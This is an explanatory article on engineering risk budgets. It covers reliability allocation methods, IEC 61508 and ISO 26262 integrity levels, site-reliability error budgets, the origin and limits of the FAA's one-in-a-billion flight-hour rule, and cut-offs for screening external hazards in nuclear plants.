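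Whether the total of 19 in the last column is a mistake depends on which failures count. Varuvel and Pruno (2018), in *Reliability allocation technique for complex system of systems*, object that AGREE misses its target whenever an importance is below one. Reliability Analytics' *Reliability Allocation* works through a system of four equally complex modules that needs a reliability of 0.9 over four hours. When one module's importance falls from 1 to 0.1, its allowed average time between failures drops from 152 hours to 13, and the four reliabilities then multiply to only 0.684. But nine out of ten of that module's failures do no harm, and counting only the harmful ones gives a system reliability of 0.9 again.

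The larger danger is a wrong estimate of importance. If the true importance of the sensor in the two-channel example is 0.5 instead of 0.1, harmful failures of the channel rise from 10 to 14 per million hours. Technicians also have to repair all the harmless failures.

The US Department of Defense describes several other methods. If there are no failure records, engineers can rate each part from 1 to 10 for intricacy, immaturity, operating time and harshness of environment, and multiply the ratings. In an example with subsystems like a missile's, the guidance system gets 32 percent of the failure allowance and the structure 8 percent. Another method minimizes the total effort needed to meet the system's target. For example, three subsystems with reliabilities of 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90 have a combined reliability of 0.61, and the system needs 0.70. If a given improvement takes the same effort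 in each subsystem, the method raises the two weaker ones to 0.882 and leaves the best unchanged. The ARINC method would require an improvement in all three.

These allocations are only as good as the assumption that failure rates are constant and independent. *Assessment of Reliability Allocation Methods for Electronic Systems* (2025), a review of the field, lists eight failure times for an electronic part in a machine tool, ranging from 190 to 15,601 hours. They average about 4,400 hours, and a constant failure rate based on that average implies that 80 percent of such parts survive the first 1,000 hours. Other standard failure curves fitted to the same data give quite different survival estimates. Eight failures are too few to show which curve is right, but many designers have no more data than that.

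The review concludes that allocation is a faulty idea, especially for electronics built from off-the-shelf parts. Buyers can't order a lower failure rate for these parts, so designers should estimate the reliability of what is available and check whether the whole system will meet its goal. This is good advice for someone assembling a laptop, but someone developing a new motor needs a target before there is a motor to measure. The US Department of Defense also treats the shares as provisional, so if current technology can't meet one of them, the designers change the design and divide the allowance again.

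### Fixed bands in industry and cars

Some standards, such as the industrial standard IEC 61508, sort reliability targets into bands. Engineers first work out how reliable a safety function has to be, which determines its band. Suppose a chemical tank would overpressurise once every ten years and burst without a shutdown system, and the company will tolerate one burst in 5,000 years. The shutdown system may then fail at most once in 500 demands, which falls in the band called safety integrity level 2.

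| Safety integrity level | Function needed at most once a year: failures per demand | Function needed more often or continuously: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

Each band applies to the whole safety function, so the pressure sensor, the controller and the valve have to share its allowance for failure. The two-channel system with the hidden failure, at 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, would fall in the band for level 3. The original figure of 10⁻¹⁰ is below the standard's lowest band, which ends at 10⁻⁹.

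These bands come from the second edition of the standard, published in 2010, which was still the latest published edition in June 2026. That month, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) registered the final draft of the third edition's software part for formal approval.

Carmakers use ISO 26262, whose second edition dates from 2018. It defines four automotive safety integrity levels, from A to D, with D the strictest. Its targets for random hardware failures apply separately to each safety goal, such as preventing the airbag from firing without a crash. Level A has no numerical targets, and some of the targets for B and C are only recommendations.

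| Level | Rate of breaching the safety goal, per hour | Share of the failure rate that can't breach the goal alone | Share of the remaining failure rate that doesn't stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | below 10⁻⁷ | at least 90% | at least 60% |
| C | below 10⁻⁷ | at least 97% | at least 80% |
| D | below 10⁻⁸ | at least 99% | at least 90% |

If a car had the two-channel system, its rate of 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour would meet the hourly targets for levels B and C, and no single failure could disable it. But the problem with channel B would leave half of the system's failures hidden, so the system would miss even the last column's 60 percent target for level B.

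Even level D's rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour would allow up to four breaches of each safety goal every year across a million cars that each run for 400 hours a year.

### A budget meant to be spent

People who run large websites often see an unused allowance for failure as a missed opportunity, whereas an aircraft designer is pleased to have some left over. In site reliability engineering, Google's approach to running online services, a team sets a service level objective, such as 99.9 percent of requests succeeding. The remaining 0.1 percent is the error budget. Over 30 days, or 43,200 minutes, it allows 43.2 minutes of complete outage. Thurgood (2018) calculates in *Example Error Budget Policy* that the same budget allows 1,000 errors for a service that receives a million requests in four weeks.

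The budget is meant to settle a recurring argument between developers, who want to release new features, and operators, who want stability. According to Thurgood's model policy, changes cause roughly 70 percent of outages. Developers can keep releasing as long as some of the budget remains. According to O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE*, 100 percent is the wrong reliability target for almost everything, with exceptions such as pacemakers and anti-lock brakes.

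Teams track how fast they are using up their error budget with the burn rate, which is the fraction of requests failing now divided by the fraction allowed. If 1 percent of requests fail against an allowance of 0.1 percent, the burn rate is 10, and a 30-day budget will run out in three days. A common setting alerts an engineer when the burn rate averages 14.4 over an hour, because an hour at that rate uses 2 percent of the 30-day budget. The alert may also require a high burn rate over the last five minutes, so that it stops soon after someone fixes the problem. A slower alert, averaged over several days, detects lower but sustained failure rates.

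If the service exceeds its error budget for the past four weeks, Thurgood's policy halts all releases except security fixes and the most urgent repairs until the service meets its objective again. Google Cloud (2018) describes such a freeze as a last resort. A freeze works only if people have agreed to it beforehand. Google's *Implementing SLOs* requires everyone with a stake in the product to approve the objective, the operators to agree that they can meet it, and the organisation to commit to using the budget in its decisions.

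The services a website depends on can also use up its downtime budget. If it needs five services and each is available 99.9 percent of the time, they can cause up to 216 minutes of downtime a month. The website would then miss its own 99.9 percent target, which allows 43.2 minutes, even if its own code never failed. At 99.99 percent each, the five could still use half of that allowance. The same addition applied to the sensor, the computer and the motor. Here, though, a shared cause of failure would reduce the total downtime. If all five services always went down together, users would lose 43 minutes a month instead of 216.

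A team can avoid some of these losses by making the website work temporarily without the other service, perhaps by showing a stored copy of the data. Thurgood's policy requires the team to work on reliability if a review of an outage finds a way to do this. The team may carry on with new features if the cause was a company-wide network problem or another team's service whose releases are already frozen, which is fair to the team even though users lose the same number of minutes.

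### Outages that end and harm that doesn't

An error budget suits outages because they end and most of the damage can be undone. A shopper who can't open a page can try again in an hour, and the outage eventually drops out of the budget's four-week window. Deaths and permanent data loss can't be undone, so the harm accumulates from one window to the next. A storage service that irretrievably lost 0.1 percent of its customers' files each month would have lost about 1.2 percent after a year.

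Very rare failures also can't be managed by tracking how much of the allowance has been used. Suppose a fleet with the hidden-failure problem flies a million hours a year. At 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, it would lose the flight-control function about once every 20 years. Until the first loss, the measured burn rate would be zero, although the true rate was fifty times the limit. One loss would use up a thousand years' allowance. The airline can usefully track failures of single channels, since it should see about 20 a year if its inspections find them all. But it would still need the fault tree to work out from those failures how often the pair would fail.

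Averages can also hide how failures are distributed. A budget of 43.2 minutes covers 43 one-minute interruptions, which many users would hardly notice, or one 43-minute outage, which could be disastrous for a service that dispatches ambulances. Over a year, a 99.9 percent target allows nearly nine hours of outage, all of which could fall on one day. A service can also meet the target while one user in a thousand is locked out all month. Thurgood's policy partly addresses this by requiring a review of any incident that uses more than 20 percent of the four-week budget, which is about eight minutes of complete outage.

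MathPages' *Normalized Average Probability* raises the same concern about aircraft, where a low average can hide a few flights with an unacceptable risk. On 199 out of 200 flights, the two-channel aircraft takes off with both channels working, and its chance of losing both is about 10⁻¹⁰. On the other flight, channel B has already failed undetected, and the chance is 10⁻⁵, ten thousand times the limit.

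## What does the limit of one in a billion flight hours permit?

The two-channel aircraft had to keep the loss of its flight-control function below 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, the limit for failures that would kill several people. FAA guidance once came close to letting engineers ignore failures this rare. *System Design Analysis* (1982), the agency's first guidance to use the figure, described extremely improbable events as "so unlikely that they need not be considered to ever occur", unless engineers judged otherwise. Since 1988 the FAA has defined them as events that nobody expects to happen during the operating life of all airplanes of one type. Designers have to analyse such a failure and then argue that it is rare enough. Meeting the limit of one in a billion is therefore necessary for a design to be accepted, but the design must also pass other tests.

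### How regulators arrived at the number

The figure goes back to Concorde. According to the FAA, British regulators in the 1960s put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They concluded that all the catastrophic system failures on the new airliner, taken together, should stay below 10⁻⁷ per hour. To check this, someone would have had to analyse every hazard on the aircraft and add up the results, which the regulators found onerous and somewhat impractical. So they assumed that an airliner has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions, and gave each an equal share:

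10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The weakest number in that calculation is the assumed total of 100 catastrophic conditions. *AMJ25.1309 Change15*, an older version of the European regulators' guidance, describes this number as "arbitrarily" assumed, and the rule doesn't cap how many such conditions an airliner may have. If an airliner had 300, each exactly at the permitted limit, their combined probability would be 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, three times the original allowance.

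The accident rate was also approximate. In an account from the International Federation of Airworthiness, systems had been causing about four accidents per ten million hours, so a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour required a fourfold improvement. In the FAA's account, the limit only kept the rate from getting worse.

Computer scientists often explain the limit differently. Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, imagines a fleet of 100 airplanes of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, for a total of about 10⁷ hours. Each airplane has ten systems, and each system has ten potentially catastrophic failures. If none of these hundred failures is to be expected in the life of the fleet, each can have a probability of at most about 10⁻⁹ per hour.

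Under that budget, 100 possible failures, each with a probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour, still give an expected total of one catastrophe over 10⁷ hours, which means a 63 percent chance of at least one. The chance is as low as 1 percent only for a particular failure named in advance.

The account based on accident rates is the documented history. The FAA ties it to a named standard from the Concorde programme, and the European guidance repeats it. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) gives both accounts and credits the one based on fleet hours to a 1982 book by Lloyd and Tye. The fleet-hours account helps explain what the number means, but it appears to be a later illustration. It has still spread, and Pike, who calls the number part of the folklore of safety-critical systems, gives only this account.

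### From inconvenience to catastrophe

The limit of 10⁻⁹ applies only to the worst of five classes of failure condition.

| Class | Typical effect | Limit in words | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | None | None |
| Minor | Slightly lower safety margins, slightly more work for the pilots | Probable: may happen once or more in the life of each airplane | about 10⁻³ |
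| Major | Significantly lower margins, significantly more work for the pilots, possibly injuries | Remote: unlikely in the life of any one airplane, but may happen several times across a number of them | about 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Pilots too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injuries to a few other people | Extremely remote: may happen a few times in the life of all airplanes of the type | about 10⁻⁷ |
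| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the airplane | Extremely improbable: not anticipated in the life of all airplanes of the type | about 10⁻⁹ |

The limit is approximate. Data on component failures are rarely precise, so the FAA may accept a result up to three times the limit for the two worst classes of failure. A calculated 3 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour can therefore pass. The FAA asks for no calculation for minor failures.

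The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a rule that took effect that September, put the verbal definitions into the regulations but left the numbers in guidance. Manufacturers may follow that guidance or use another method. Meeting the numbers provides "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence" that a design complies.

Each step down the table cuts the permitted rate by a factor of 100, so a failure's classification matters a lot. During consultation on the 2024 rule, Canada's regulator argued that any death should count as catastrophic. The FAA disagreed, citing long practice and consistency with Europe, and kept a hazardous class that allows for deaths among "a relatively small number" of people. An earlier draft had defined a small number as one. The FAA dropped that note after manufacturers objected, so manufacturers still decide what counts as a small number based on airplane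 size, the number of people aboard and fleet size.

### Single failures

The original British standard gave no number for an individual catastrophic failure condition, because regulators held that no single failure should be able to cause a catastrophe, however unlikely. When they later adopted 10⁻⁹, they did not apply it to single failures. US regulations now require that a catastrophic failure condition be extremely improbable and that it not result from a single failure. If the loss of one bolt in a control linkage would bring down the aircraft, a calculated failure rate of 10⁻¹² per hour does not make the design acceptable. The designer has to add a second bolt or change the linkage so that the aircraft can survive the loss of that bolt.

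Another part of the 2024 rule requires designers to work out how system failures change the loads on an aircraft's structure. Bombardier, Airbus and the Canadian regulator wanted to exclude single failures that a manufacturer had shown to be extremely improbable, while Boeing supported including single failures whatever their probability. The FAA included them all, concluding that leaving some out would reduce safety. It has long held that nobody can show a single failure to be extremely improbable. The corresponding European rule does not explicitly mention single failures.

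As a narrow exception, designers may disregard a failure if any knowledgeable, experienced person would "unequivocally conclude" that it would not occur. The FAA does not accept a calculated probability, however low, as justification for this.

A single failure may also be acceptable if it would be catastrophic only in conditions that are extremely remote. Fire in a cargo compartment, for example, has an accepted probability of 3.5 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour. A designer may protect the compartment with one fire-protection system and no backup if any single failure that disables the system meets the standard for a major failure condition. Separate rules cover some other dangers, including burst engine rotors, propeller debris and jammed flight controls.

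### When experience overrules the calculation

Even for a combination of failures, the FAA will not accept a calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour on its own if relevant experience indicates that the failure condition can occur. Suppose a fault tree gives 10⁻¹⁰ per hour for losing both channels of a system, and an airliner with the same equipment then loses both. If the fleet has flown ten million hours, the chance of seeing even one such event was one in a thousand by that estimate, so it is more likely that the fault tree left something out.

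The agency also applies its numbers only to "statistically controllable" contributors to a hazard, a phrase it does not define. Random breakdowns clearly qualify. For software, the agency looks for a disciplined development process, set out as a list of objectives that grows with the severity of the possible failure. In the 1992 industry guidelines, Rushby counts 28 objectives for software whose failure would be minor and 66 for software whose failure could be catastrophic. These objectives all concern the program's correctness, and meeting all 66 does not yield a failure rate.

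Some of the inputs to the calculation are also very uncertain. To estimate the danger from a broken stall-warning system, an analyst needs to know how often airliners get into a situation that calls for the warning. The FAA lists two figures that analysts may use without further justification. In-service observation gives one in 100 flights, and a 2017 study by the Netherlands Aerospace Centre gives four in a million. These differ by a factor of 2,500, so the choice between them could move a result from one class of the table to the next.

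### One hidden failure away from disaster

Before 2024, US regulations allowed a manufacturer to certify an airplane that a latent (undetected) failure could leave one further failure away from a catastrophe, as long as the combined probability of the two failures was below 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. The FAA said it changed the rules because of accidents and incidents in service, some of which it blamed partly on insufficient standards for latent failures.

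The new rule covers any catastrophic pair of failures in which either one could stay hidden for more than one flight. The manufacturer must show that adding more protection, such as a monitor or another backup, would be impractical. It must also show that, once the hidden failure has happened, the remaining risk of catastrophe is remote, meaning about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour or less. The probability that the hidden failure is present must not exceed one in 1,000. If several hidden failures could each combine with the same second failure, this limit applies to the sum of their probabilities.

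The FAA's example of a fault tree with seven cut sets, which came to 8.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour in total, shows the effect. Five of the seven are pairs with a hidden failure:

| Pair | Probability that the hidden failure is present | Rate of the second failure, per hour | Rate of both, per hour | Result under the 2024 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 × 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁷ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Fails |
| B | 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Fails |
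| C (same hidden failure as B) | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻¹⁰ | Fails |
| D (same second failure as C) | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻¹⁰ | Passes |
| E | 10⁻⁶ | 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.5 × 10⁻¹³ | Passes |

Every pair is well within the limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, and so is the whole tree, but three of the pairs do not pass. In pair A, technicians check the hidden item only every 1,000 hours, by which time it has a one-in-250 chance of having failed. Checking it every 250 hours would reduce that chance to one in 1,000.

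More frequent checks would not make B and C acceptable. Once their shared hidden failure has happened, either of two further failures would be catastrophic, at a combined rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. That rate is three times the permitted risk and does not depend on how long the hidden failure lasts. The designers need more reliable parts, another backup, or a monitor that reveals the hidden failure before the next flight.

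The rule therefore limits both how often an airplane may fly with no protection left and how dangerous those flights may be. An average over all flights can conceal both. The older limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour still applies. A pair of failures that only just met both new requirements would have a rate of 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁸ per hour, ten times that limit. For the two-channel aircraft, the older limit is stricter. It allows only about 20 hours between inspections of channel B, while the one-in-1,000 requirement would allow 100.

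The FAA asked an advisory committee for consistent criteria in 2006 and received its recommendations in 2010. Europe adopted them in January 2020, and the United States followed more than four years later. The American rule applies to new designs submitted for certification, so most of today's airliners did not have to meet it.

### A fleet of ten thousand

The verbal definition of extremely improbable depends on the size of the fleet, because it covers the total life of all airplanes of a type. The number does not. With 100 airplanes, as in Rushby's example, the two fit together reasonably well. But suppose a manufacturer sells 10,000 airplanes and each flies 3,000 hours a year for 30 years. The fleet accumulates

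10,000 × 3,000 × 30 = 9 × 10⁸ flight hours

A failure condition exactly at the limit would then occur 0.9 times on average. If the type had a hundred such conditions, its operators should expect 90 catastrophes, or three a year.

| Fleet | Total flight hours | One condition at 10⁻⁹: expected occurrences | Chance that it occurs at least once | A hundred conditions at 10⁻⁹: expected occurrences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
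| 100 airplanes for 33 years | about 10⁷ | 0.01 | 1% | 1 |
| 1,000 airplanes for 30 years | 9 × 10⁷ | 0.09 | 9% | 9 |
| 10,000 airplanes for 30 years | 9 × 10⁸ | 0.9 | 59% | 90 |

The phrase "is not anticipated to occur" does not fit an event with a 59 percent chance of happening. A condition would need a rate of about 10⁻¹¹ per hour to have a 1 percent chance of occurring in the largest fleet. For the chance that any of a hundred conditions occurs to be 1 percent, each would need a rate of about 10⁻¹³ per hour.

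The Boeing 737 and Airbus A320 families have each reached this size, with more than 10,000 deliveries, although each family spans several generations with different systems. Rushby pointed out in 2011 that production runs, annual flying hours and service lives had all exceeded the values assumed in the fleet-hours calculation, but the limit was still one in a billion.

The 90 catastrophes are the number the limit would tolerate, not a forecast for a real fleet. A manufacturer has to bring the probability of every condition down to 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, but many will end up far below that. Pair E is below it by a factor of 1,500. The FAA also asks for a "sufficiently conservative" case that the failure will not occur in the entire life of all airplanes of the type. Read literally, this requires the maker of a very large fleet to do better than 10⁻⁹. The agency ultimately wants no such failure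 on any large airliner, but it can certify only one type at a time. It has not published a limit that becomes stricter as the fleet grows.

### What accident rates can show

The FAA defends the limit by pointing to experience in service. It says it has kept the values from the Concorde programme because that experience shows the resulting level of safety "continues to be acceptable". It credits fail-safe design and the use of judgment alongside calculation. It adds that the numbers are not goals for the accident rate, although British regulators derived them from such a goal.

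The overall record is good. IATA, the airlines' trade association, counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024. If the average flight lasted two hours, that is one fatal accident per 12 million flight hours, or about 9 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. The British regulators had allowed 10⁻⁷ per hour for system failures alone, so the 2024 rate from all causes was slightly below the old allowance for that one cause. But seven is a small count, consistent with a long-run average of anywhere from about three to 14 a year.

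These figures suggest that real airliners are much safer than the limit requires. If each had a hundred catastrophic failure conditions, each with a probability of exactly 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, system failures would have caused about eight catastrophes in the same number of flight hours. The actual number was less than one if systems still cause about a tenth of fatal accidents, the share British regulators estimated in the 1960s.

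It is harder to say how much the limit contributed to this safety record. Rushby attributes the most significant recent improvement in safety to systems that warn pilots when they are about to fly into the ground, an accident that used to account for half of all aviation deaths. These systems would have reduced those deaths whether regulators had set the limit for system failures at 10⁻⁸ or 10⁻¹⁰. The record also comes mostly from airplanes certified under earlier rules, so it will be many years before it provides much evidence about the 2024 requirements for hidden failures.

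Accident rates also cannot confirm that a particular failure condition meets its limit, because a fleet can fly for decades without a loss even when the probability is far above the limit. If the failure had a probability of 10⁻⁸ per flight hour, ten times the limit, 1,000 airliners flying a total of three million hours a year would still have a 40 percent chance of retiring after 30 years without it happening.

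## When do nuclear engineers leave a hazard out?

Airliner designers have to analyse every failure condition that could bring the aircraft down, however small its calculated probability, but nuclear engineers can leave some hazards out. An earthquake, a flood, a falling satellite or a swarm of jellyfish in the cooling-water intake could all cause trouble at a power station, and analysts don't have time to model every such event in detail. They therefore screen the hazards, which means making a rough estimate for each one, dropping those that pose too little danger, and building detailed models of the rest. A dropped hazard normally adds nothing to the plant's calculated risk.

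The usual measure of danger is the core damage frequency, the estimated number of accidents per reactor-year that would damage the core. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance *RG 1.200, Rev. 3* defines core damage as an accident in which the core loses its covering of water and overheats, and enough fuel is severely damaged to harm people off the site if the radioactive material escaped. The containment building may still hold that material in, so core damage doesn't always lead to a release.

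### Shortening the list

EPRI's *Screening and Prioritization of External Hazards*, guidance from a research institute for the electricity industry, starts with a list of about 68 hazards, of which some 50 are natural, 12 are human-made and 6 fall into other categories. Analysts add any others specific to the site, then apply qualitative tests. They drop a hazard if it can't occur there, if it develops slowly enough for staff to protect the plant, if the plant's design already allows for something worse, or if it can't damage the equipment needed for a safe shutdown.

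*Screening of External Hazards in Belgium* (Golovchuk and Van Opstal, 2018) describes how engineers screened hazards at the country's two nuclear sites, Tihange and Doel. They started with 73 natural and 24 human-made hazards. They left out permafrost and avalanches because neither site has them, and tides at Tihange because they don't reach it. They left out rodent infestations because staff would have time to deal with them, and hail because it would do no more damage than the aircraft crashes and tornado debris that the designers had already considered.

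The Belgian analysts applied numerical tests to the remaining hazards. They could drop a hazard that occurs less than once in a million years, or one that adds about 10⁻⁷ a year to the core damage frequency. For falling satellites, they assumed the debris reaching the Earth each year would destroy one square kilometre in total. The Earth's surface covers 510 million square kilometres, so the chance of a hit on any particular square kilometre is about 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year.

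They also dropped solar storms, which can knock out the power grid, but on weaker evidence. A very severe storm comes about once in 150 years. The analysts multiplied that rate by 0.1, their engineering judgement of the chance that such a storm would do serious harm in Belgium. The resulting core damage frequency was around 10⁻⁷ a year, right at the cut-off. It would have been ten times higher without the factor of 0.1, so this rough guess probably decided whether solar storms were left out.

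Four groups of hazards remained and needed fuller treatment: earthquakes, external floods, loss of the main cooling-water supply and loss of power from the grid.

EPRI recommends a stricter cut-off near a "cliff edge", where a slightly stronger event does far more damage. This happens when water overtops a sea wall, as it did at Fukushima in 2011. The Belgian analysts lowered their frequency limit from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ a year for hazards close to such an edge. Analysts also have to consider hazards that occur together, confirm their assumptions by walking around the site, and repeat the screening if the climate or nearby industry changes.

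### One percent of the risk

The NRC accepts two numerical tests for US plants, and a hazard needs to pass only one. Both require a deliberately pessimistic analysis.

- The hazard contributes less than 10⁻⁶ a year to the core damage frequency.
- The hazard for which the designers planned occurs less than 10⁻⁵ times a year, and would damage the core less than one time in ten if it did occur.

The chance of core damage once a hazard has struck is the conditional core damage probability. Multiplying the two limits in the second test gives 10⁻⁵ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁶ a year, the same figure as in the first. (An analyst can also drop a hazard if the plant meets the NRC's standard review criteria for it.)

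A limit of 10⁻⁶ makes sense for an older reactor. According to *Screening of Other External Hazards in Generation III+ and Generation IV Nuclear Power Plants* (Fiely, Gaussa and colleagues, 2026), it is about 1 percent of 10⁻⁴ a year, the highest total at which the NRC accepts voluntary changes based on risk calculations. Omitting one hazard therefore makes little difference. But the limit applies to each hazard separately, as at the New Mexico repository. If all 68 hazards on EPRI's list were just below it, they would add up to nearly 6.8 × 10⁻⁵ a year, about two-thirds of 10⁻⁴.

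Under the NRC's guidance on fires inside a plant, analysts may skip detailed modelling of a room whose estimated fire risk is small enough, but they must still add the rough estimate to the plant's total. This saves nearly all the work without counting the risk as zero. The same practice would suit external hazards, because analysts who use a numerical test to leave one out already have an estimate to add.

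The normal cut-off can be too high for newer reactors. Westinghouse's AP1000, a recent design, has a core damage frequency of about 4 × 10⁻⁷ a year from internal events such as pump failures and pipe breaks. Under the normal test, analysts could leave out a flood or storm with a core damage frequency of 9 × 10⁻⁷ a year, more than twice the risk from internal events. The NRC therefore tells analysts to adjust the cut-off for designs with a much lower baseline risk, such as those with an internal-event frequency below 10⁻⁶ a year, but it provides no formula for doing so.

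By the same noise-floor argument, a hazard that is negligible against the background risk of an old reactor can be significant in a safer one, even though it is no more likely.

### Different countries, different cut-offs

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's survey *Examination of Approaches for Screening External Hazards for Nuclear Power Plants* (2019) found a wide range of figures.

| Where | Figure per year | What it limits | Kind |
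|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 10⁻⁶ | core damage from one hazard | cut-off |
| Canada, existing reactors | 10⁻⁷ | large radioactive release from one hazard | cut-off |
| Switzerland | 10⁻⁹ | core or fuel damage from one hazard | cut-off |
| ASAMPSA_E, a European research project | 10⁻⁷, or 1% of the plant's total if that is lower | fuel damage from one hazard | recommended cut-off |
| Finland | 10⁻⁵ | how often a hazard exceeds the design level | design value |
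| Germany | 10⁻⁵ for earthquakes, 10⁻⁴ for floods | how often a hazard exceeds the design level | design value |
| Russia | 10⁻⁴ for natural hazards, 10⁻⁶ for human-made ones | hazards considered in the design | design value |

The Swiss cut-off is a thousand times lower than the American one, so a hazard that adds 10⁻⁸ a year could be left out of a US analysis but kept in a Swiss one. The design values, by contrast, set how severe an earthquake or flood the plant must withstand, and engineers may still have to study worse ones. In Finland, for example, external events rarer than 10⁻⁵ a year count as "design extension conditions", which lie beyond the ordinary design basis but remain part of the safety case. Instead of using a cut-off, German regulators generally specify how designers must treat each hazard, down to the model of fighter jet to assume in an accidental crash.

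The Nuclear Energy Agency complains that many of the documents give a number without explaining it. Few address uncertainty or specify whether the number applies to the mean, the median or some upper bound. That choice can matter more than the difference between two countries' rules. The agency cites an estimate for small leaks of reactor coolant whose 5th and 95th percentiles differ by a factor of 1,000. If uncertainty that wide follows a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), the mean is about nine times the median. With a cut-off of 10⁻⁶, a hazard with a median of 5 × 10⁻⁷ would be left out if the cut-off applied to the median, but kept if it applied to the mean, which would be about 4.5 × 10⁻⁶.

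The agency also discusses an absolute threshold based on global disasters. Plant analysts leave out asteroids more than five kilometres across, which hit the Earth about 5 × 10⁻⁸ times a year, and they leave out wars and pandemics, which are much more common. These omissions don't justify leaving out every rarer event to keep the analysis balanced. A giant asteroid would kill people whether or not anyone had built the reactor, but a rarer local flood might cause a nuclear accident that a higher wall would prevent. And if analysts were wrong to omit wars, omitting more events wouldn't correct the mistake.

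### When a meteorite no longer falls below the line

In a paper presented at a Pittsburgh conference in July 2026, Fiely and colleagues set the cut-off for the newest reactors at 1 percent of the internal-event frequency. That frequency is about 10⁻⁶ a year, so the cut-off is 10⁻⁸ a year. This is too low for a simple calculation to rule out meteorites.

Their method begins with a formula for how many objects wider than L kilometres hit the Earth each year:

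N = 1.84 × 10⁻⁶ × L⁻²·³⁵⁴

The formula gives 0.0108 impacts a year worldwide for objects wider than 25 metres and 0.0021 for objects wider than 50 metres. The difference, 0.0087, is the rate for objects between 25 and 50 metres across, or about one impact every 115 years somewhere on Earth.

The next step is to find how close such an object would have to land to threaten a plant. The authors used an online impact calculator and assumed dense rock arriving at 23 kilometres per second and an angle of 45 degrees. They took the blast wind as the main danger and counted the plant as damaged if the wind reached 100 miles per hour, which happens within 24 kilometres. A circle of that radius covers about 1,810 square kilometres, or 3.5 millionths of the Earth's surface. The rate at any one plant is therefore

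0.0087 × 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 3.1 × 10⁻⁸ per year

This one size range exceeds the new cut-off by a factor of three.

| Diameter of object | Impacts on Earth per year | Damage radius | Damaging impacts per plant per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1,500 m | 7.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1,350 km | 7.9 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 100 to 200 m | 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 50 km | 5.1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 50 to 75 m | 1.3 × 10⁻³ | 22 km | 3.9 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 25 to 50 m | 8.7 × 10⁻³ | 24 km | 3.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
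| 3 to 10 m | 1.5 | 1 km | 9.3 × 10⁻⁹ |
| The other 12 size ranges together | | | 8.7 × 10⁻⁹ |

The paper gives a total of 6.15 × 10⁻⁸ a year, but its 17 rows add up to about 6.6 × 10⁻⁸. The discrepancy doesn't affect the result, because either total is at most a fifteenth of the cut-off for older reactors and more than six times the cut-off for new ones.

If the analysts had screened each size range separately, 16 of the 17 would have fallen below the cut-off. Splitting the remaining one into narrower ranges would have removed meteorites from the analysis entirely, though the danger from them would have been the same. A cut-off therefore means little unless analysts also decide what counts as a single hazard (philosophers have the same trouble with dividing a risk into small pieces).

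The Belgian analysts also estimated the danger from meteorites. They counted only objects of around 100 metres or more, which arrive less than once in 5,200 years, and gave them a damage radius of about 25 kilometres. Their inputs give a frequency of about 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ a year, some 80 times lower than the figure from Fiely and colleagues. Either figure would have been low enough to leave the hazard out in Belgium. With a cut-off of 10⁻⁸ a year, engineers would leave it out if they used the Belgian figure but keep it if they used the higher one.

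Solar storms and volcanoes pose a similar problem. Fiely and colleagues estimate that storms stronger than the one in March 1989 occur about 0.02 times a year. They assume that each has at most a one-in-a-million chance of causing core damage, so these storms would cause core damage at most 2 × 10⁻⁸ times a year. They also cite an estimate of 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ a year for a super-eruption at Yellowstone. If we assume that the eruption would destroy a nearby plant, this is above even the old cut-off.

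### Is the extra work worth doing?

Fiely and colleagues say this effort brings no measurable benefit to public health and safety. All five work for Westinghouse, which sells the AP1000 and would save money if the NRC required less analysis. They may still be right, but their three proposals need checking against their own figures.

Their first proposal is to compare each hazard with the plant's total risk instead of the risk from internal events alone. Including fires, floods and an allowance for earthquakes, the AP1000's core damage frequency is 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ a year, so a 1 percent threshold would be about 2 × 10⁻⁸ a year. This comparison is sensible because it measures an omitted hazard against all the risk that analysts have counted. But meteorites would still exceed the threshold by a factor of about three.

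The second proposal would leave out events that would certainly destroy the core, however strong the plant. Estimating their frequency more precisely can't help improve the design, and such events would probably devastate the surrounding area too. The third would leave out disasters on a continental or global scale, such as meteorites over 1.5 kilometres wide. The case for this is stronger than it appears from the table. If an impact of that size anywhere on Earth counts as damaging the plant, the contribution from such impacts rises from 7.9 × 10⁻⁹ to 7.1 × 10⁻⁷ a year, and no change to a reactor would make much difference to the outcome.

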